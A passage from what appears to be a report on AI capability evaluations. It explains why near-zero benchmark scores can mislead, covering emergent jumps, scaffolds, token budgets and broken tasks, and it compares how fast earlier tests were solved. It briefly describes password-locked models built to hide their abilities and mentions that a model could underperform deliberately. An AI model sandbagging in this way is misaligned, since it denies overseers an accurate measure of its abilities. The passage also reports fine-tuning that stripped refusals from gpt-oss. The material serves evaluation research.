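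Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with continuous metrics, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it got no better than 0.75. A model gets that score by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, since 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early improvement therefore didn't mean that the models had begun to give the correct answers more probability than guessing would. Someone who tracked the Brier score without calculating its value for pure guessing could have mistaken the improvement for progress on the exam.

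This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything, but it has limits. Scores rose gradually after the tipping point rather than jumping. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the exams, so they did not rule out a scoring effect on the word problems. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how the model divides it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning threshold. A developer whose model hasn't reached a tipping point doesn't know whether one exists or where it is.

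Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, dispute the evidence that emergent abilities are a mirage. They point out that some of the supposedly smooth GPT-3 curves are irregular, and that the graphs with extra test questions use a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise in accuracy from below 10% to nearly 100% between two model sizes looks unremarkable. They also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If a model answers 2724 when asked to add 4237 and 5487, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724.

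The objection about the scale is correct, but it doesn't refute the whole case. A curve can be regular enough to extrapolate and still rise enormously between two models. The objection about arithmetic seems more serious for anyone who hopes to use a smoother metric as a warning, because partial credit helps only if it tracks what the full task requires.

Berti and colleagues also cite jumps that appear even when scoring gives partial credit, including one in French-to-English translation. Its metric, BLEU, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human version. Schaeffer and colleagues had already argued that BLEU isn't smooth either. A short translation can have every word right and still score zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the human version, so the translation example is weak evidence that the ability itself jumped.

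Newer experiments suggest that the choice between "real" and "mirage" is too simple. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the runs split into one group that had learned the task and another that hadn't, and the share of successful runs grew smoothly with size. In a related experiment with 80 runs of partly reset language models, the split remained under a continuous metric. A developer that trains only one full-size model per generation gets a single draw from this distribution, so even if it knew the trend perfectly, it could predict only the odds that the next model has the ability.

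A change in the training data can also produce a jump. In another study that Berti and colleagues summarise, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, learning rose sharply, and the change showed in validation loss, a continuous measure. A new mixture of data could presumably raise a near-zero score just as suddenly, with no increase in model size.

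Sun and Wang (2025) found the opposite pattern in a much larger sample. They analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 entries, and saw gradual curves with no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, although some curves fell as well as rose. However, the sample combines models with different designs and training data. If each model family jumps at a different size, the average can still look smooth.

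In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in the internal workings of models during single training runs. They do not yet know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism.

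### Metrics found after the jump

Even where a smooth measure exists, researchers often find it too late to use as a warning. A well-studied example comes from small networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Such a network memorises its training examples early, stays near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Researchers analysed the trained network to work out the method it had learned, then designed a measure of how far that method had formed. The measure rose steadily while the test score stayed flat, but they could design it only because they already had a network that had succeeded.

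Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for such internal warning signs is retrospective. The argument that sudden jumps are a mirage has a similar weakness, since Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance after GPT-3's jump was well known. It is easier to show afterward that some metric would have risen smoothly than to choose the right one in advance. Researchers have made a few real forecasts, for example by using PassUntil, as Hu and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning smaller models on the task.

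### Unequal, linked and recoverable steps

For agents, the obvious measure is the success rate on individual steps, q. The baseline success rate for a task of k steps is then q^k, but real steps are rarely equally difficult or independent, and agents can correct many mistakes.

Suppose 31 of 32 steps succeed 98% of the time and the remaining one succeeds 5% of the time. The average success rate is about 95%, so the formula predicts a completion rate of 20%, but the true rate is 2.7%. If the next model brings the hard step up to 98% and improves nowhere else, its completion rate will be 52%. Averages hide such bottlenecks, and removing one can make an end-to-end score jump.

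Sol's results on Doing Life may be an example. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that got this far 30% of the time would pass each step about 94% of the time, and the chance that all three runs would then fail before the end is well under 1%. More likely, something near the end was much harder for Sol than the earlier steps, or the runs hit a limit on time or tokens.

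The number of steps is also a poor way to compare difficulty across different kinds of work. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents in simulated physical environments can fail after only a few actions, while web agents handle a similar number. A value of q from one field may therefore be of little use in another.

Tasks with linked steps cause a different problem. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came in. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best performer in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

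Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Larger models had the same weakness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a similar clustering of errors in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered.

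If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the average accuracy over whole runs includes the lower accuracy that follows a mistake. But success on a task that allows no mistakes depends only on the accuracy up to the first one. Using the overall average as q in q^k therefore underestimates the completion rate.

Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at even four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. If we assume that V3 succeeds half the time at four steps and R1 at 100, the formula gives completion rates of 0.4% and 80% on a 32-step task. A near-zero score for V3 would have been accurate but almost useless for predicting R1's score.

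An agent's ability to recover from mistakes can matter as much as its ability to avoid them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which an agent is on track, off track or has failed for good. At each step, an agent on track has a 3% chance of going off track, and an agent off track has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, it has about a 5% chance of being on track after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step off track, that rises to about 60%. The rate of new mistakes is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who measured only that rate would miss the improvement.

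The numbers are illustrative, but there seems to be room for such gains. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR attributes most of the growth in models' time horizons to better reliability and error recovery. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time.

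Scaffold developers can also raise the success rate of individual steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) proposes dividing a task into the smallest possible pieces, so the model handles one at a time. Badly formatted output can then serve as a sign that the reasoning behind it is also wrong. These per-step gains compound just as gains from a better model do.

### Predictable jumps and real ones

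If the underlying progress is smooth, evaluators can forecast a jump in the pass-or-fail score by measuring the step success rate. The models in the table with step success rates of 85% and 90% would both probably score zero out of ten, but ten attempts by the better one include nearly a hundred steps, enough to estimate its step success rate to within roughly three percentage points. If the next model again makes a third fewer mistakes, its completion rate will be about 11%, and it will have a 69% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Evaluators who recorded the steps could expect that first success in advance, but those who kept only the two scores of zero would have no sign of it.

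For some dangers, the harm depends almost entirely on whether the task is completed, so the sharp pass-or-fail curve describes the risk better than the smooth one does. If an attacker takes over a company's network, the company is no better off because the average number of steps passed rose gradually. The mirage paper gives some reason to think that certain jumps can be forecast, but no reason to think that their consequences will arrive gradually. When Stanford HAI reported on the paper, it nevertheless suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

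Gradual improvement makes a pass-or-fail score of zero less reassuring, because models of very different ability can all score zero. On a 32-step task, a model that passes half its steps and one that passes 90% will both usually fail all ten attempts, although the second is close to its first success. If an ability instead depends on a sudden internal change, the step records may look equally poor until it happens, and even a careful evaluator could have no warning.

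## When a low score reflects the test setup and not the model

A model can score zero on something it is able to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss. The released version scored 0.0 on a set of written biology questions because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and it beat the human expert baseline on the same questions.

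The rule of three does not protect against a false zero, meaning a zero from a model that could do the task. A thousand refusals would lower the upper limit on the success rate to 0.3% without showing what the model knows. The table lists common causes of false zeros and signs that might alert an evaluator.

| Cause | What an evaluator might notice |
|---|---|
| Too small a token, turn or time limit | Runs end while the model is still making progress, and a larger limit raises the score |
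| Poor scaffold | The model loses track of earlier results, or finds the answer and fails to submit it |
| Missing tools | Error messages about programs or packages that aren't installed |
| Broken task or grader | No model ever passes, or stronger models do worse than weaker ones |
| Refusal | The model declines, or describes a plan without carrying it out |
| Too few attempts | Runs differ widely, and a few come close |
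| No task-specific training | The score jumps after training on a handful of worked examples |

A model could also underperform deliberately, in which case an evaluator might see none of these signs.

### Tools and scaffolds

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. One part tested buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The model had to find an input that made the program print a score it could not reach in normal use. The best average result was 0.05 out of 1, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

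Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the program's whole source code and had to reply immediately with the finished input, without writing out any reasoning or trying an input first. They built a framework called Naptime, which let the model look up parts of the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its answer worked. With Naptime and up to 16 steps per attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00.

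The jump from 0.05 to 1.00 compares single attempts in Meta's test with ten attempts in Naptime. With one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in Glazunov and Brand's rerun of Meta's test and 0.71 in Naptime. Twenty attempts at Meta's test raised the score only to 0.20, all of it from partial solutions that needed little more than an input of the right length. So most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason, and an evaluator who only repeated the original test would have missed it.

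On a second test, in which the model had to crash a program, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but the tools account for less of that gain because some of the programs had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. With that weakness removed and a more reliable crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt without Naptime and 0.32 with it. Over twenty attempts, it scored 0.32 without Naptime and 0.55 with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly lower on one attempt with Naptime (0.19) than without it (0.22). Smaller models struggled to combine several tools in one run, so an elaborate scaffold can also cause low scores.

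The wording of the task also affected scores. Neither Meta's prompt nor the first Naptime prompt for the buffer-overflow test mentioned a flaw to exploit. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 over twenty attempts with Naptime, and 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gains from simpler methods on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag puzzles. Google DeepMind had reported 29% with Gemini 1.0, the benchmark's creators 40% with GPT-4, and another team 72% with specially designed tools. Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% with ordinary command-line tools, better prompts and five attempts per puzzle.

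These percentages aren't directly comparable. The models differed, and Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 puzzles that their agents had no way to solve, mostly because the puzzles relied on unavailable internet resources. The comparison within their study is fairer. With a setup close to the benchmark's original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the remaining 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. With the improved setup, in which the stronger o1-preview wrote the plan and GPT-4o did the rest, the agent solved 81 in five attempts.

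The earlier setup allowed the agent ten actions and showed it only 500 characters of each command's output. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Having the model write down its reasoning before each action helped most. With that in place, agents solved two to eight fewer puzzles when any one of the other improvements was removed.

The benchmark's creators recorded 0 out of 4 in one category, binary exploitation, which means attacking compiled programs. Turtayev and colleagues excluded three of those four puzzles, and their agent solved the other one. Their total score may be slightly too high, though. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, probably because some puzzles were trivial and others had appeared in its training data.

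### Broken tasks and agent logs

Some tasks are impossible for any model that follows the instructions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% of them are broken. In one broken task, the instructions specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two.

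In the audit, an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the code and studied earlier attempts, and five software engineers reviewed each task separately. The agents and a supervising researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some faults can raise scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete work through. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the broken tasks they pass must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

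Evaluators can often find such faults in an agent's log, the record of everything the model received, wrote and did during a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which evaluators learned from logs that a score was too low. Researchers at Transluce raised a cyber score by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it was underestimating models on a cyber evaluation because they refused in some runs and stopped engaging with the task in others.

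Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline section of τ-Bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the section's 50 tasks. They counted a task as passed only if an agent succeeded in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

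Dropping tasks that nearly everyone fails would raise any average, so this result depends on whether the faults were real. Amazon researchers reviewed the tasks separately and agreed with the original reviewers on 41 of the 50. Language models flagged nearly all the faulty tasks, but also some that the human reviewers considered sound: 12 of the 35 flagged by GPT-5 and 9 of the 33 flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a safety test, wrongly flagging sound tasks errs on the side of caution, because it discounts genuine failures and so overstates the model's ability.

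Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing how often a problem with the test setup appears in failed and in successful runs, to tell whether the problem or the model's inability caused the failures. If a program is missing equally often in both, its absence probably isn't causing the failures. With a score of zero, there are no successful runs to compare, so the evaluator has to fix the suspected fault and run the task again, or let the model continue from the point where the fault stopped it.

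Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains a zero that is hard to interpret without such a rerun. Meta gave its own model and three others ten attempts at breaking into each of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box. No model took over a machine, though on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps, with the correct result supplied after each failed step. The agents had only a command line and Python, and each attempt ended after 15 minutes. Meta chose that limit because successful runs usually finished much sooner, but no model succeeded on these machines, so those runs were presumably on other, probably shorter, tasks. Meta's explanation for the zero is that the models can't yet keep track of a long attack and build on earlier steps, but a lack of time or tools could have produced the same result.

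### Refusals and task-specific training

In the same report, Meta noticed that gpt-oss sometimes answered hacking puzzles with general advice instead of attempting them. Meta suggested that this might have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hardest group of puzzles, compared with 64% on the easy ones. An automatic grader records such a soft refusal as an ordinary failure, so only someone who reads the log will notice it.

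Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss by rewarding a copy for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag puzzles. Some scores remained low after this training. The model still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, and it did worse than OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the further-trained model did not reach the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. These results are much better evidence of inability than the original 0.0, because they came after a serious attempt to raise the scores.

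Evaluators still need to know whether training would bring out an ability that a model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters answered as poorly as one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then trained the locked model without the password and measured how much of its performance returned. Because the password revealed the model's true ability, they could tell how much the training had missed.

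A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on other kinds. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, still often worked when the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise a good answer.

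The study gives evaluators a good reason to try fine-tuning before they accept a score of zero, but the method has limits. Low-quality demonstrations recovered less of the models' ability, no matter how many the researchers used, so fine-tuning is least reliable for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. On a task of explaining errors in code, even good demonstrations never restored full performance. Reinforcement learning needs at least occasional successes to reward, which is a problem when the score starts at zero. The models in the study were also small and hid their abilities behind a password, while a real model might fail to show an ability for very different reasons. This kind of training also doesn't show what a model could do with better tools.

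### Token budgets

A model that could solve a task may fail it because it runs out of tokens first. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of token budgets on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, they gave six models the same scaffold and between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the record grew too long. The researchers also used AISI's data from two cyber tests with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens.

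The gains varied greatly by subject. Raising the budget from the usual published level to the largest added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, an expert mathematics test, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. It added only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and on the medical benchmark HealthBench. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

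Repeated submissions also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Someone testing an exploit gets such feedback immediately, while someone following a laboratory protocol may wait days or weeks. A ban on resubmission therefore probably affects low cyber scores more than low biology scores.

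Larger token budgets need not be very expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the last.

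A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

AISI nevertheless caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates its main measure of cyber progress, the time horizon at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap makes results comparable over time. If this year's models had twenty times the budget of last year's, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the models. The cap is also necessary because the newest models otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate a reliable horizon.

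The capped figure is far too low to serve as an upper limit on ability. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases the estimated time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, but the larger budget almost certainly lengthens the horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges and expects scores to keep rising beyond that.

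The estimated pace of progress also depends on the token cap. Newer models make better use of large token budgets, and for models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A capped test can therefore understate the gap between two generations when an attacker can pay for longer runs.

To check whether a token budget is large enough, evaluators can see if the score is still rising when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and call the growth weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This works badly for a score of zero. A model that needs 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones would score zero at both 5 and 10 million, so the curve would look flat. Counting completed steps helps, provided the model completes more steps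 as it uses more tokens. By that count, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score before reaching 100 million tokens, which suggests a real limit on its ability with that scaffold. Three of the five models were still improving.

### How much elicitation is enough

A zero means little unless the evaluators state how hard they tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that without those details, a claim about ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* suggests reporting the money spent, and contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. On one cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. Ten runs would cost less than $40 and would all fail about 84% of the time, so evaluators who stopped there would probably record a zero for something many criminals could afford.

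METR has published guidelines for deciding which failures to count. Evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available, and then read the failed runs. Some failures are spurious, such as refusals, software bugs, or an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. These have easy, general fixes, so evaluators should repair them or count the run as a success. Other failures are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. Evaluators should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks but count them as failures in the final test.

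Other failures fall between these and involve trade-offs, where a fix for one task might cause trouble on others. For example, a model may run out of tokens because it checks every step so carefully, but telling it to hurry may make it do worse on other tasks. Evaluators can repair such failures during the final test, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept whatever remains.

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every major cause of failure on the practice tasks, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. They should then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin is large enough. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model and having another team try to beat the result. It calls the guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation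 this way or checked that the categories of failure behave as expected.

Any rule for when to stop trying to elicit a capability is partly arbitrary, since there is always another prompt, tool or training run to try. A well-funded laboratory may also elicit abilities that no likely attacker could. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore assesses developers on whether their elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers and whether they state the resources they assume.

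Those assumptions vary widely. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in training models and at least $1 million worth of computing. Meta assumed that a malicious user of its open-weight model would not be an expert in developing language models, and left out fine-tuning designed to remove refusals or increase harmful abilities. Meta's assumption seems hard to defend for a model that anyone can download, because one expert can remove the refusals and share the result with everyone else. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

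The same budget can also buy attackers more over time. Irregular points out that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 a year later. An evaluation budget that matches what attackers can spend on release day may therefore become too small while people are still using the model, even if its weights never change.

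## How fast competitions and general benchmarks left near-zero scores

We can estimate how long a near-zero score will last by looking at what followed earlier ones. The useful figure would be a base rate, meaning the share of all tests with near-zero top scores that a later entrant clearly passed within, say, a year. There doesn't seem to be a proper count. In the best-known cases, passing took from a few months to more than four years, but these cases are probably not typical.

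### The DARPA Grand Challenge

On 13 March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles competed in a race across the Mojave Desert organised by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete the 142-mile course within ten hours, but none finished. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) gives the best distance as about 7 miles, or 5% of the route. The vehicle that went furthest, Sandstorm, ran aground after 7.4 miles when it took a sharp bend six inches off line, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*. Another vehicle crashed into a fence, and some never moved.

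DARPA held a second race 19 months later, on a different desert route of 132 miles. Five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, and three others also beat the ten-hour limit. The fifth, TerraMax, stopped overnight and needed about 13 hours of driving. Thirteen vehicles, more than half the field, stopped within 26 miles.

DARPA described the contest as largely a software race, because every vehicle that started in 2005 was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford's team had a rough version of the complete system running by December 2004 and then drove it for many hundreds of miles. DARPA had also doubled the prize, and applications rose from 106 to 195. It's hard to say how much each of these changes contributed, or whether the new route was easier.

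The 2004 distances gave some indication of who would do well in 2005. Carnegie Mellon's team had gone furthest, and its two vehicles came second and third the next year. But Stanford's team, which won in 2005, had no earlier score because it formed only in July 2004.

Seven miles was also a poor guide to how long success would take. If a vehicle fails at a constant rate per mile, it needs to average about 190 miles between failures to have an even chance of finishing a 132-mile course. Sandstorm had managed 7.4 miles on its one run, so success required roughly a 26-fold improvement. It came 19 months later, sooner than most people would probably have guessed from that figure.

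Shorter tests of the new vehicles gave better warning. In May 2005, DARPA staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs on a 200-metre course. At a qualifying event that ended three days before the race, 23 of 43 vehicles completed a 2.5-mile course at least once, and five completed it three times. DARPA found that results on both tests correlated well with distance in the race. R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* reports that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, concluded from the qualifying runs that the vehicles would go far beyond the 2004 distance. The forecast was much less reliable for individual vehicles. Mojavaton completed the qualifying course on its first attempt but covered only 23 miles of the race.

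### AI benchmarks

The table lists AI tests on which the best score was once about 5% or lower. For ARC-AGI-1, this was the best score by a language model. A score of at least 50% counts as a clear pass. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, and the later score listed isn't always the first to reach 50%, so AI may have passed some tests sooner than the table shows.

| Test | Early score | Later score of at least half | Time between |
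|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (expert-written mathematics) | under 2%, November 2024 | 50%, GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 16 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5%, July 2025 | 88%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 11 months |
| Olympiad proofs | under 5%, US olympiad, March 2025 | 83%, international olympiad, July 2025 | 4 months |
| SWE-bench (software engineering) | 2%, October 2023 | 62%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 16 months |
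| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 76%, o3 preview, December 2024 | more than 4 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | under 5%, March 2025 | 89%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 63%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Erdős (open problems) | 3%, September 2026 | none at launch | |

Few of these pairs are clean comparisons. The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, and within weeks OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch later measured about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or tested on a different set of problems. Neither score was near zero, but the size of the increase depended on who ran the test.

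GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in October 2025, beating the runner-up by one problem out of 48, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% the following spring. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, a few months before the company's Fable 5 scored 88%. By September, Astra had reached 97.6%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model. The scores for Fable 5 and Astra come from a revised version of the test. Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised scores, so they account for some of the apparent progress between 38% and 88%.

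The olympiad row combines two contests. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT graded models' written proofs for the 2025 US math olympiad, and every model in their first round scored below 5%. Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 of 42 points at that year's international olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The later models were different systems and probably used far more computing time, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast any one kind of model improved. Still, it shows that a near-zero score can stop describing the best systems within months.

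SWE-bench also changed between the two dates. The 2% is from the full benchmark, while the 62% is from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had checked for unfair tasks.

### The slow case

ARC-AGI-1 is the best evidence that a near-zero score can last. François Chollet introduced this set of puzzles in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People average about 30 seconds per puzzle. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Extending that trend in a straight line would have predicted a score of 50% in about 2060.

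In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which cost about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, attributed the jump to a change of method, inferring that o3, unlike earlier models, searched through many possible chains of reasoning before it answered. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. The old trend may therefore have been a fair forecast for models without such reasoning, and it failed because OpenAI built a different kind of model.

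There had been some signs that computers could solve the puzzles, though not in the GPT scores. In 2020, the winner of a public contest solved about 20% of them with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. A 2024 contest entry reached 53.5% by training further on each puzzle during the test. OpenAI's o1, which came between GPT-4o and o3, had also scored much higher than GPT-4o. The near-zero scores therefore applied only to one family of methods, and anyone who watched only that family would have missed these signs.

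The size of o3's jump is also uncertain, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without those puzzles when it published the result.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero much sooner. Its tests are small games whose rules and goals the player must discover, and its score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. Claude Opus 4.6 led the early ranking with 0.50%, according to R&D World. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

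In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between turns. The scaffold had already affected Sol's low score, which tripled when OpenAI enabled two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even on the standard scaffold, the best score rose from under 1% to well over half in about six months.

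Once models had worked out a game's rules, they tended to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected them to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. If understanding a game is nearly all or nothing, a model that understands none of the games gives little sign of how close it is to understanding one.

These histories allow a rough count of how often the next listed model also scored near zero. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each followed a near-zero score with another of 5% or less, and o1 then rose above that level. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 stayed near zero, while Sol and Opus 5 did not. The next model was therefore still near zero in four cases and above it in three. Seven cases from one benchmark series can't support a percentage, but they suggest that predicting another failure can be right once or twice in a row and then badly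 wrong, and that the score itself can't be used to tell when the change will come.

### Tests that stayed low or rose gradually

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark, tested five models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Models had one attempt and a $300 budget per problem to write a proof or disproof that the proof-checking language Lean accepted. In these first results, Astra scored 3% (two problems) and the other four models scored 0%.

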